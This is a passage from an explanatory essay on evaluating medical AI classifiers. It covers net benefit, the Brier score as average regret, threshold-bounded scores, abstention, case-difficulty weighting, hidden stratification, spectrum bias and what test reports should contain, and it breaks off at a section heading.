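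Net benefit at a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper. Another model in the simulation exaggerated in the same way around 10% instead of 50%, so every patient stayed on the same side of the threshold. Its net benefit was still 0.231, but its Brier score was 0.442, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by predicting 50% for every patient. The exaggeration doesn't matter if the model is used only for one decision at 10%, but it matters a great deal if a doctor tells patients their risk or if some patients would choose another threshold.

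### The Brier score as average regret

The Brier score is a squared difference, but it has an exact interpretation in terms of harm. In their critique of classifier evaluation, Flores and colleagues define regret as the harm of a decision compared with the right one. For a user with decision threshold t, a false alarm has a regret of t and a miss has a regret of 1 − t. At a threshold of 10%, these are 0.1 and 0.9, so a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

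Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to a woman who has cancer, and users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Users with thresholds up to 20% operate and have no regret. The others don't operate, and their regret is 1 − t, where t is their threshold. This falls steadily from 0.8 just above the 20% threshold to 0 at 100%. On a graph, it forms a triangle with a base and height of 0.8, so the average regret across all users is 0.8 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.32. The squared error for this woman is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, twice the average regret.

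The same reasoning works for any case. If a positive case has an estimate of s, the average regret is (1 − s)² / 2. If a negative case has an estimate of s, users with thresholds up to s raise a false alarm that costs t, and the average is s² / 2. Averaged over all cases,

average regret = Brier score / 2.

Flores and colleagues' theorem omits the factor of 2, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) includes it. The omission doesn't change which model ranks higher, but the Brier score has to be halved to be read as an amount of harm. For ADNEX, average regret was 0.067 before recalibration and 0.059 after.

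Log loss also adds up regret over all thresholds, but it weights each threshold t by 1 / (t × (1 − t)). Thresholds near 0 and 100% therefore count much more than those near 50%, so log loss suits decisions where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

### Averaging over thresholds nobody would use

In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected that the Brier score does not measure clinical usefulness, because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. The derivation shows they were right about the averaging. Half of the weight goes to users with thresholds above 50%, who think an unnecessary operation is worse than a missed cancer. The 5% to 40% range that clinicians proposed for ADNEX gets only 35% of the weight.

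Flores and colleagues reran the objectors' simulation, in which 20% of patients are ill. These are four of its eight policies:

| Policy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded score, 5% to 20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
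| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The figures fit a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50 for the first test, and the reverse for the second, so the two tests have the same balanced accuracy. A doctor with a threshold of 5% or 10% should clearly prefer the sensitive test. Yet the specific test has a much better Brier score, and even treating no one scores better than the sensitive test. For a test that answers only yes or no, the Brier score is the share of wrong answers, so, like accuracy, it treats a false negative and a false positive as equally bad.

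The last column is Flores and colleagues' reply. Instead of averaging regret over all thresholds, they average it over a plausible range from a to b. The calculation is short:

1. Raise every estimate below a to a, and lower every estimate above b to b.
2. Compute the Brier score of these clipped estimates.
3. Subtract the Brier score that a perfect forecast would have after the same clipping.
4. Divide by b − a.

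The result is again twice the average regret. For example, treating no one has a regret of 0.2 × (1 − t), which averages 0.175 as t goes from 5% to 20%, and the value in the table is 0.35.

The bounded score ranks the sensitive test first, as net benefit does at 5% and 10%. Its ranking of all eight policies was close to that of net benefit at 5%. The reply therefore accepts the objection to the ordinary Brier score and answers it by changing the range.

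The Brier scores in the rerun look wrong. A model described as underestimating risk scores 0.15, which is better than the 0.17 of the model described as well calibrated, and the two have the same AUC-ROC. With a million simulated patients, distorting a calibrated model's predictions should not improve a strictly proper score such as the Brier score, so the "well calibrated" model was probably not calibrated. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two tests.

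The choice of threshold range can change which model scores best. Guidelines on preventing breast cancer with the drug tamoxifen have used risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models for this decision. Three had a Brier score of 0.0263, and the fourth, which they had tuned to a 2% threshold, had a worse score of 0.0415. On the bounded score for that range, the fourth model was best, with about 18% less regret than the others, though they give no confidence intervals for this difference. The tuned model is a good choice only for this decision. Its probabilities are poor outside the narrow range, so a doctor should not quote them to patients.

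Bounded scores that clip estimates to a fixed range are proper but not strictly proper, because they treat all estimates past the end of the range the same. If the range ends at 40%, for example, an estimate of 99% counts the same as one of 40%.

Zhu and colleagues propose a smoother way to allow for differences between patients, using a weight that peaks at the most plausible threshold and falls gradually on both sides. In one of their examples the peak is at 12.5%, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues object that experts can usually name the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds but have no basis for saying how quickly the weight should fall. The ADNEX clinicians gave only a range, so the simpler method fits what is known for that model.

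Both methods assume that the burden of treatment varies with a user's threshold but the harm of an untreated illness does not. Like an average of net benefit, they are therefore less suitable here, where people have different thresholds because they disagree about how dangerous the illness is.

### Letting the classifier abstain

Cabitza and Campagner assumed that an unsure model should abstain. The direct way to test a model on this is to let it abstain, then report the share of cases it answers and its accuracy on those cases.

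Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 scans, half of them positive, and performs equally well on both classes. Its higher probability is 0.55 for 200 scans, 0.75 for 300 and 0.95 for 500, so it gets 110, 225 and 475 of them right. A hospital can choose how sure the classifier must be before it answers:

| Minimum probability for an answer | Share answered | Accuracy on answered scans | Wrong answers | Scans referred to a doctor |
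|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% | 190 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 87.5% | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 95% | 25 | 500 |

Neither column of percentages is enough alone, since a classifier could reach 100% accuracy by answering one easy case.

At τ = 0.75, with its other terms neutral, H-accuracy gives this classifier 0.72, but no user would see that accuracy. A hospital that wants an answer for every scan gets 81% accuracy, and one that lets the classifier abstain below 0.75 gets 87.5% on the four fifths of scans it answers. If the classifier instead reported every top probability as 1, its H-accuracy would rise to 0.81, even though the penalty was meant to encourage abstention and this version could not abstain, because all its answers would have the same confidence.

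How often a classifier should abstain depends on how bad a referral is compared with an error, counting the doctor's time, the delay and the doctor's own mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally bad and a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the three rows of the table are equivalent to 190, 140 and 125 errors, so the strictest rule is best. If a referral is 0.3 times as bad as an error, the totals are 190, 160 and 175, and the middle rule is best. In general, a case should be referred when its chance of error is greater than the harm of a referral as a fraction of the harm of an error. Applying this threshold requires calibrated probabilities, although drawing up the table requires only that the classifier be less sure of the cases it gets wrong.

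When a miss is worse than a false alarm, the most doubtful cases are those near the decision threshold, which is below 50%. If ADNEX gives a woman a 12% risk of cancer and her surgeon uses a 10% threshold for the advanced operation, the decision is close, even though the probability of a benign tumour is 88%. A second opinion is more useful for her than for a woman with a 50% risk, who should clearly have the advanced operation. A rule that refers patients when the higher of the two probabilities is low would refer the second woman instead of the first.

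### Reliability near the threshold and for a single case

A model used for one decision at a fixed threshold does not need to be calibrated everywhere. Flores and colleagues point out in their paper on clinical priorities that it is enough if the estimated and actual risks are on the same side of the threshold. If the prevalence or the costs may change, the model should be calibrated over the whole range of thresholds that could result.

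Zamagni and Barbati (2025), in *Integrating Calibration into the Evaluation of Clinical Utility*, propose a measure that reduces a model's net benefit according to its calibration error and how uncertain that error is. Errors near the decision threshold count most. Zamagni and Barbati tested the measure on 3,672 pregnancies in which the fetus was small for its age, 13% of which had a bad outcome. At a 30% threshold, the adjustment lowered net benefit from 0.08 to 0.04 for a random forest, from 0.05 to 0.03 for a boosted-tree model, and from 0.02 to 0.01 for logistic regression, but did not change the order of the three models.

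The deduction probably doesn't measure anything real. Net benefit is calculated from patients' actual outcomes, so it already falls if bad probabilities lead to bad decisions. Subtracting a further 0.04 from the random forest's net benefit is equivalent to counting four extra missed cases per 100 pregnancies, even though the model didn't miss them. The calibration error near the threshold is useful because it indicates how much harm a small change in threshold could do, but it is clearer as a separate figure.

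Doctors also want to know how far to trust the answer about the patient in front of them. *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) proposes two figures for this. One is the Local Predictive Value, the share of right answers among test cases with a similar confidence score. If a classifier reports 99% confidence but was right on only 81% of the test cases with about that score, the doctor sees 81%. This corrects the main fault of the 2019 penalty, which used the model's confidence without checking it against the model's results.

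When few test cases have similar confidence, the share of them that the classifier got right is unreliable. The Credible Predictive Value therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine that share with the classifier's overall predictive value. Suppose the classifier was right on all eight test cases with similar confidence, and on 81% of cases overall. If the overall figure is given the weight of ten cases, the combined estimate is (8 + 8.1) / 18, or about 89%, instead of 100%. On benchmark sets of medical images, Cabitza found that large gaps between the share and the combined estimate identified cases where the similar cases were too few or misleading.

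Both figures still describe a group of cases with similar scores. Two women with the same ADNEX estimate may have different true risks if the model is calibrated differently before and after menopause, so Van Calster and colleagues drew separate calibration plots for premenopausal and postmenopausal women. A doctor who knows a patient belongs to a group where the model does badly should trust its answer less than either figure alone would justify.

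## Case difficulty: where the right answers fall

A classifier with good probabilities can still be right mainly on cases that its user would get right without it. Cabitza and Campagner added difficulty weights to H-accuracy because experts need advice mainly on hard cases and can overrule it on easy ones.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose that 80 of every 100 cases are easy and 20 are hard. An expert working alone gets 98% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones right, or 78.4 + 12 = 90.4 cases in all. Two models each get 84 right. Each does equally well on both classes, so both have an accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 0.84. Now let the expert ignore the model on easy cases and follow it on hard ones:

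| | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Total right, working alone | Expert's total with this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 98% | 60% | 90.4 | |
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 84 | 86.4 |
| Model B | 84% | 84% | 84 | 95.2 |

Model B raises the expert's total by almost five cases, while model A lowers it by four. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would reject both, because the expert is more accurate than either model. Accuracy therefore understates B's usefulness.

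Weighting cases by difficulty separates the two classifiers. If easy cases get a weight of ½ and hard ones a weight of 1, as in the knee study, A scores (40 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.40) / 60 = 0.77 and B still scores 0.84.

The weighted score can also mislead a buyer, because H-accuracy doesn't account for how well the expert does alone. If A got 55% of the hard cases right instead of 40%, its weighted score would rise to 0.82, but an expert who followed it on the hard cases would still get fewer cases right (89.4) than without it. A model helps this expert only if it gets more than 60% of the hard cases right.

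### How to measure difficulty

Someone first has to decide which cases are hard. There are several ways to do this, and each can mistake something else for difficulty:

| Measure | What it can confuse difficulty with |
|---|---|
| Experts' ratings from "very easy" to "very difficult" | The rater's own skill |
| The least specialized group that could solve the case | How specialized the disease is |
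| Experts' error rate on the case | Wrong reference labels, and luck if there are few readers |
| Experts' confidence | Temperament, and mistakes that nobody notices |
| Item response theory | Wrong reference labels |
| Errors of other models | A shortage of similar training cases |

The radiologists in the knee study rated each case by the least specialized group that could solve it, because people think a task is easy if they know how to do it. These groups are easy to tell apart, and Cabitza and Campagner allowed for differences within each group by asking what a "large majority" of its members could solve. They also mention a possible fifth level for cases that only a few of the best subspecialists could solve.

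This makes the ratings more comparable, but a radiologist still has to guess how a trainee would read a scan. Raters may also confuse difficulty with severity. In an unpublished study of 1,153 wrist X-rays from the same hospital, the "complex" cases were comminuted fractures, in which the bone has broken into several pieces. Such fractures may be hard to repair without being hard to see. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network for detecting hip fractures that found all 169 comminuted ones in its test set.

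Ratings and confidence also make a case that fools everyone look easy. If all 13 radiologists overlook a faint tear, they may all call the knee healthy and rate the case as easy. The error rate reveals such a case if the reference label is right.

However, error rates are noisy. If radiologists in general would get a case wrong 20% of the time, a panel of 13 could easily make anywhere from zero to five errors on it. Using the same readers both to pick out the hard cases and to measure how well experts do on them also biases the results. Some cases will be in the hard group only because these readers happened to get them wrong, so experts will look worse than they are, and a model will look better by comparison. Using separate readers for the two tasks avoids this.

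Item response theory, which test designers use to put exam questions on a common scale, estimates the difficulty of the cases and the ability of the readers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A reader whose ability equals the difficulty of the case has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one who is two units better has an 88% chance. Yes/no questions need a version of the model that allows for guessing, because a coin toss gets half of them right. Since the model accounts for who read which case, a case doesn't look hard just because weak readers were assigned it. Cabitza and Campagner suggest a simpler correction, in which a case counts as harder if a top performer finds it difficult than if only weaker readers do.

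The Rasch model assumes that all readers would put the cases in the same order of difficulty. It also treats a case with a wrong reference label as extremely hard, because good readers keep "failing" it. A label may be wrong if the best readers are marked wrong on the case more often than the weakest.

Developers can rate case difficulty without experts by training several models and counting how many misclassify each case. This is practical even for very large test sets, but it measures what is hard for those models. If developers use the errors of the model they are testing, it will do poorly on "hard" cases because its own errors were used to label them hard.

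### Failures that an average conceals

Sorting cases by difficulty won't reveal a weakness unrelated to what experts find difficult. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a more general problem, which they call hidden stratification. A class such as "lung cancer" contains several distinct kinds of case. If nobody has labelled them separately, a high overall score can hide failure on an important one.

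Their main example is a network that looks for 14 conditions on chest X-rays. One of these is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. When a radiologist looked through the network's errors, he noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible:

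| | Share of cases | AUC-ROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The network's overall AUC-ROC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87. It had apparently learned to use chest drains as a clue. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a correct label.

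A simple calculation shows how little the overall figure depends on these patients. Because AUC-ROC compares random positive cases with random negative ones, the overall value is the average of the two subgroups' values, weighted by their shares. If the network had been guessing on every untreated patient, the result would have been 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85. (The same formula gives 0.91 for the actual subgroups instead of 0.87, so the overall figure probably rests on slightly different labels.)

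The hip fracture network had the same problem on a smaller scale. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had described as subtle. The subtle fractures were 6% of the fractures but about a third of the misses. With only 38 cases, the true sensitivity for subtle fractures could be from about 76% to 96%.

Some gaps don't matter much. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, another network had an AUC-ROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the gap would affect patients, because worn joints are rarely an important or unexpected finding.

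They compare three ways of finding such subgroups. An expert can list the important kinds of case in advance and label them all, which takes a lot of work and misses any kind the expert didn't think of. An expert can instead look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook rare ones. Or a program can group the cases by the features the network computes, and an expert can then inspect the groups with the most errors. In the chest X-ray test, 17% of the pneumothoraces in the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few. For the bone and joint X-rays, the groups hardly differed.

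Developers often compare results by age, sex or hospital because they have those data, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients don't always match these groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that grouping cases by the network's own features can also miss failures. Training makes those features less sensitive to differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a machine took the image. Such differences can still cause errors, even though they may no longer show up in the features.

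A large study of software that flags brain bleeds on CT scans suggests that some real classifiers resemble Model A. Willemink (2026), in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, reports that the software did best on large, recent bleeds in several parts of the brain, which radiologists already detect well. It did worse on bleeds that were small, older or confined to one part of the brain. A language model produced the study's reference labels from radiologists' reports, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling errors. Similarly, Bosbach, Schoeni and Senge (2025), in *Novel Artificial Intelligence Chest X-ray Diagnostics*, found that AI systems in routine use matched radiologists on common findings but agreed with them less on rare ones and on X-rays of patients lying down.

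### Test cases that are clearer than real ones

Hidden stratification can mislead users even when the test set has the same mix of cases as the clinic. Spectrum bias arises when the mix differs, typically because the test set contains clearer cases than doctors see in practice.

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, a study from 1992, measured this for the dipstick test for urinary tract infections. Doctors first estimated how likely each patient was to have an infection, and a laboratory then cultured the urine. The dipstick's sensitivity was 92% among the 107 patients whom doctors had considered likely to be infected, who had many typical symptoms, and 56% among the other 259. The 56% is imprecise. Its printed 95% interval is 3% to 79%, which is so lopsided that the 3% is probably a misprint for 30%, but even 79% would be well below 92%.

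A buyer can't correct for this with the local prevalence alone, because the formulas for restating a test result assume that sensitivity stays the same. Here the sensitivity depends on w, the share of infected patients who have typical symptoms:

sensitivity = 0.92 × w + 0.56 × (1 − w).

If half of the patients have typical symptoms, the figure is 74%. A manufacturer who tested the dipstick only on patients with typical symptoms would report 92%, and the four counts would not show that other patients had been left out.

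*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, warns that vendors' test sets may contain too many X-rays with obvious disease, which inflates the results. Clean samples can have a similar effect. *AI‐Augmented Hematological Signatures for Equitable Detection of Hereditary Hemolytic Anemia Carriers* reviewed 85 studies of AI that detects carriers of inherited anaemias from blood samples. Only 12 used ordinary clinic samples, and all 12 had lower sensitivity than comparable studies with research-grade samples. Sensitivity was 86.2% instead of 91.5% in one study from Yemen, and 82.3% instead of 89.1% in one from Somalia. These gaps come more from sample quality than from disease stage, but in both cases a buyer would get worse performance than the test results suggested.

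Researchers sometimes use the term "spectrum bias" for a test set that merely has too many positive cases. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, a 2025 study from one Norwegian hospital, deliberately included far more precancerous samples than a clinic would see, and notes that the classifier's precision would be lower at a realistic prevalence of 5% to 10%. Readers can adjust precision for prevalence with the usual formulas, but adjusting for unusually clear positive samples also requires a record of how clear each one was.

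Testing on every patient, in order of arrival, avoids both problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, notes that comparing an algorithm with clinicians on a fixed test set gives little evidence of how the algorithm will do with consecutive patients and uncertain symptoms.

### Weighted utility

Some cases matter more than others for reasons besides difficulty. Cabitza and Campagner suggested in 2019 that the difficulty weight could also include how rare or serious a case is. Campagner and colleagues developed this idea into weighted utility, their score based on each case's relevance and the raters' hesitation over its label. In *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy*, Natali, Campagner and Cabitza say the score should reward avoiding the errors with the worst consequences, helping with crucial cases, and not guessing.

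A simplified score, which leaves hesitation out, shows how case weights can generalize net benefit, as weighted utility does. Each case has a relevance w, and t is the decision threshold:

weighted net benefit = [sum of w over true positives − t / (1 − t) × sum of w over false positives] / sum of w over all cases.

If all the weights are equal, they cancel and leave ordinary net benefit. Dividing by the weight of the positive cases alone would give a weighted form of standardized net benefit. Campagner and colleagues describe weighted utility this way in *A Question of Trust*.

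For example, suppose that 50 of 100 patients have cancer, 30 with obvious tumours and 20 with subtle ones. Two models each find 40 cancers and raise 18 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, both have a net benefit of 0.40 − 0.18 / 9 = 0.38. The first model finds all the obvious tumours and half of the subtle ones, while the second finds 20 of each. If subtle tumours have a relevance of 3 and all other cases 1, the first model's weighted score is 58 / 140 = 0.41 and the second's is 78 / 140 = 0.56.

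Whether the second model is better depends on what the weight of 3 represents. If missing a subtle tumour does three times as much harm as missing an obvious one, the weights belong in the net benefit calculation, which adds up harms. But if subtle tumours are only harder to see, missing one is no worse for the patient. Difficulty then matters only because the doctor would probably have found the obvious tumour anyway, and a comparison with the doctors' own decisions already accounts for that. A score that combines harm and difficulty in one weight is also harder to interpret than net benefit, because 0.56 no longer corresponds to any number of cancers per 100 patients.

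Hesitation is also ambiguous. A right answer may be worth more on a case that raters hesitate over, because the case is hard. But the label for that case is also more likely to be wrong, so nobody can be sure that the answer is right.

Campagner and colleagues used weighted utility to evaluate and train models in three case studies. The model they trained to optimize weighted utility had a higher AUC-ROC, which is good evidence that case weights can improve training. It is weaker evidence that weighted utility measures usefulness, because AUC-ROC doesn't measure the value of decisions.

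### Do experts overrule bad advice on easy cases?

The argument for difficulty weights assumes that wrong advice on easy cases does no harm. Natali and colleagues propose checking this by recording an expert's first judgement, the model's advice and the final decision. The advice did harm if the first judgement was right but the advice and the final decision were wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial with 572 clinicians in which a systematically biased model made their diagnoses less accurate.

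In the two-model example, suppose the expert follows the model on all hard cases and also on a share f of the easy ones, chosen without regard to whether the model is right. The expert's total is then

- 86.4 − 2.4 × f with Model A
- 95.2 − 11.2 × f with Model B.

B makes many more mistakes on easy cases, so trusting it too much does more harm. If the expert follows B on more than about 43% of the easy cases, the total falls below the 90.4 that the expert gets alone. B is still better than A at every f below 1, so the difficulty weights rank the models correctly. But the all-or-nothing weights from the knee study ignore easy cases, so they leave out the errors that could make B harmful.

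An expert can overrule advice only on cases she sees. If software determines which scans a radiologist reads first, or which messages a moderator sees at all, its mistakes on easy cases can do harm before anyone can correct them.

### Uncertain labels

Hard cases are also the ones where the reference labels are least reliable, and this can create the appearance of a weakness. Model B gets 84% of both easy and hard cases right. Suppose that 99% of the reference labels are right on easy cases but only 85% on hard ones, and that the errors of the model and the labels are independent. With two classes, the model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so the test would show

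- 0.84 × 0.99 + 0.16 × 0.01 = 83% on easy cases
- 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.15 = 74% on hard cases.

The nine-point drop comes entirely from the labels. If the model has learned from the same experts who labelled the test set, it may instead copy their mistakes and look better on hard cases than it is.

Label errors may account for some of the knee network's drop from about 95% on the easier half of the cases to 73% on the harder half. To account for all of it, about a quarter of the labels in the harder half would have to be wrong, which seems too many. In *A Question of Trust*, Campagner and colleagues use a measure of label reliability that gives less credit for agreement between unsure raters. So when raters are unsure about a case, its difficulty weight would go up, but its label is also less trustworthy. Better labels for the hard cases, for instance from surgery or later scans, would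 solve this problem, but different weights would not.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

A model may do well on cases experts find hard and badly on ones they find easy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention the well-known example of a classifier that calls any dog in the snow a wolf. A chest drain made pneumothorax easier for a network to recognize, though the disease was the same.

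The case studies of weighted utility provide slight evidence of this too. The model trained for weighted utility had an AUC-ROC of 0.92 on the cases that raters found more complex, compared with 0.895 on all cases. These cases were evidently not the hard ones for that model, although AUC-ROC can differ between groups for several reasons.

Such a mismatch can be useful, because a model that is good where people are weak can help them most. But it also makes weights based on human difficulty a poor way to find a model's own weaknesses, because they give the least weight to mistakes that no person would make.

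### Separate results or one weighted score

When difficulty weights change, the score describes a different mix of cases. If s is the hard cases' share of the total weight, then

score = s × accuracy on hard cases + (1 − s) × accuracy on easy cases.

| Weights for easy and hard cases | Hard cases' share of the weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ½ and 1 | 33% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
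| 0 and 1 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Only the first row describes the clinic in the example, where one case in five is hard. The second row describes a clinic where a third of the cases are hard, and we have no reason to think any user works in one. Cabitza and Campagner acknowledge that it is an open question how many cases to count as hard. They chose half of the knees, partly to avoid shrinking the test set too much, although the rule of thumb they cite about experienced doctors' patients would give a fifth.

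Two choices of s do have a clear meaning. One is the share of hard cases in the buyer's own clinic, which corrects for a test set with too many easy cases. The other is the share of hard cases among those on which users will consult the model. Manufacturers usually know neither figure, and both vary from one hospital to the next. If the manufacturer reports results for easy and hard cases separately, each buyer can set s to the right share.

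Reporting results separately for different groups of cases has drawbacks. With 417 cases, the hardest fifth would be 83 cases, and an accuracy of about 75% on them would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. If a developer examines 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to differ from the rest by chance alone. A weighted score carries the same uncertainty about hard cases because it gives those few cases more influence, but readers are less likely to notice the uncertainty.

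Some jobs, such as training a model or choosing among hundreds of candidates, require a single score, and for these even rough weights can be useful. A hospital deciding whether to buy one model is better off seeing the model's separate results on easy and hard cases, next to those of its own doctors on the same cases. Model B would score 84% on both kinds, while the expert would score 98% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. The hospital could see from these results that B should advise only on hard cases, which it could not tell from B's weighted score of 0.84.

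## What a test report should contain, and what no test set can show

Reporting easy and hard cases separately helps a buyer, but researchers disagree about which results to report for each group. This is partly because some want to describe one model to its future users, while others want to pick the best of many candidates.

### Four items for a medical model

Van Calster and colleagues judged their 32 measures by two requirements. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe the model statistically or weigh the harms of decisions correctly, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both requirements. Accuracy and balanced accuracy failed the first requirement at the thresholds doctors usually need. F1 was the only measure to fail both, because it ignores true negatives and so includes an unstated judgement about harm.

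For a model that supports medical decisions, they ask for four items in every report: AUC-ROC, a calibration plot of estimated against observed risks, a decision curve showing net benefit, and a plot of the estimated probabilities with a separate distribution for each outcome. In the ADNEX test, this last plot showed very low estimates for most benign tumours, and moderate to high, more spread out estimates for malignant ones.

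AUC-ROC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at different thresholds. The threshold starts so high that the model labels nobody positive, then falls step by step to zero. A guesser's curve is the diagonal of the plot, with an area of 0.5 below it. A perfect model's curve runs up the left side and along the top, so the area below it is 1.

A test with only yes or no results gives a single point on an ROC plot. If you join that point to the bottom left and top right corners, the area under the lines equals the balanced accuracy. For ADNEX's labels at the 10% threshold, this area is 0.80, compared with 0.91 under the full curve. The labels lose information because a woman with a 12% risk gets the same label as one with a 95% risk.

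In their 2026 editorial, Cabitza and colleagues call AUC-ROC misleading because it covers thresholds that no doctor would use. They would select models by average net benefit, or by a "local" AUC-ROC, over the range of thresholds doctors accept. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using only part of the area under the curve. They argue that whether a given sensitivity is acceptable depends on the prevalence and the specificity, even though a rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity" sounds reasonable.

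Both groups want reports to include net benefit at plausible thresholds, so their dispute matters less than it seems. Van Calster and colleagues also say that no AUC-ROC is high enough to prove a model useful. They include it because a low value is a sign that developers should look for better predictors. If one model has a higher AUC-ROC and another has a higher net benefit at all plausible thresholds, a doctor should choose the second.

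Their advice against balanced accuracy also has limits. They accept sensitivity and specificity as an optional addition if a report gives both, and anyone can average the two. So the average itself is unobjectionable, but it's a bad way to choose a medical model or its threshold. Their advice doesn't cover developers who use an AI judge to compare models, because such a judge may not estimate probabilities at all, and nobody acts on its individual labels.

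F1 also has a legitimate use in tasks such as marking every suspicious spot on a scan. These tasks have no natural count of true negatives, the places where the software correctly marked nothing, so specificity, accuracy and balanced accuracy cannot be computed. F1 still works because it does not use true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about such tasks. For image analysis, Baygin and colleagues point to *Metrics Reloaded* (2024), a framework from a large international consortium. Its users choose suitable measures by describing their problem, including the kind of output, the data and what matters in their field.

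### Two questions for choosing among candidates

A developer with 50 candidate models needs one number to rank them by. In their critique of classifier evaluation, Flores and colleagues choose that number based on whether the user can decide each case independently or has a quota, such as a fixed number of hospital beds. Their choice also depends on whether the developer already knows the threshold or the size of the quota.

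| | Independent decisions | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit | Precision or sensitivity among the top-ranked cases that fill the quota |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably limited to plausible thresholds | AUC-ROC or the area under the precision–recall curve |

Choosing an operation after an ADNEX estimate is an independent decision with an uncertain threshold, since clinicians proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A hospital with room for exactly 400 advanced operations instead has a known quota. Flores and colleagues consider the first situation the most common, but found that researchers mostly report measures, especially accuracy, that suit other situations.

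They reserve AUC-ROC for quotas of unknown size, whereas Van Calster and colleagues want it in every report. The objection to using it more widely is that it scores two models with different cost ratios if their estimates differ, although a missed cancer is equally bad whichever model missed it. This happens because, for a calibrated model, a threshold counts more if the model gives many patients estimates near it. The objection is a good reason not to choose a model by AUC-ROC when decisions are independent, but not a reason to leave AUC-ROC out of a report that uses it only to describe ranking.

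The guide assumes that prevalence stays the same after the test. Some users also don't fit either column because they have both a quota and a threshold. For example, a hospital with 400 places may still refuse to give the last one to a woman with a 2% risk.

### Publishing the counts

*Common Problems With the Usage of F-Measure and Accuracy Metrics* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2023) recommends that every study publish its full table of true and false positives and negatives. In its example, two tests are tried on 100 ill and 100 healthy people. One misses 20 ill people and raises 20 false alarms, while the other misses 10 and raises 30. Both tests have an accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A reader can see from the counts that the second test is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm.

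They also show how to recover the counts from papers that leave them out. As shares of all cases, the four counts add up to 1, so three suitable measures are enough. One of their examples has an accuracy of 0.706, a sensitivity of 0.430 and a false positive rate of 0.031. Since accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence,

0.706 = π × 0.430 + (1 − π) × 0.969,

which gives a prevalence of about 0.49. The test therefore missed 28% of all the people tested, or more than half of those who were ill. The example also lists a precision of 0.93, which agrees with these counts. If a fourth measure doesn't agree, the paper contains an error. And if two classifiers in the same comparison turn out to have different prevalences, their developers tested them on different cases.

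Counts describe only one threshold, however. The ADNEX counts at 10% are of little use to a surgeon who operates at 30%. Developers could report the counts at several thresholds, or publish a file with each case's estimated probability and true class. From that file, readers could compute every measure discussed so far except those that need case difficulty. Van Calster and colleagues put such a file online for their 894 women, although privacy rules prevented them from releasing the full patient data.

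### One score or several

There are good reasons to want a few adjustable measures, or ideally one, as Cabitza and Campagner do. A regulator needs a minimum standard, and a buyer comparing ten products can't easily weigh a dozen figures for each. A long list of measures also lets a manufacturer advertise whichever looks best.

Lavazza and Morasca object that a single number doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms. Adjustable weights don't fully answer this objection, because a published H-accuracy suits only readers who would choose the same settings.

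The counts and probabilities should be public even if a regulator or buyer then uses a single score, because readers can compute that score from them but can't work backwards from the score to the counts. Naming the main measure and its cost ratio before the test can prevent manufacturers from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance for a similar reason. Clinical trials already do this, with one primary outcome fixed beforehand and a list of secondary ones.

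### Guidelines on reporting and bias

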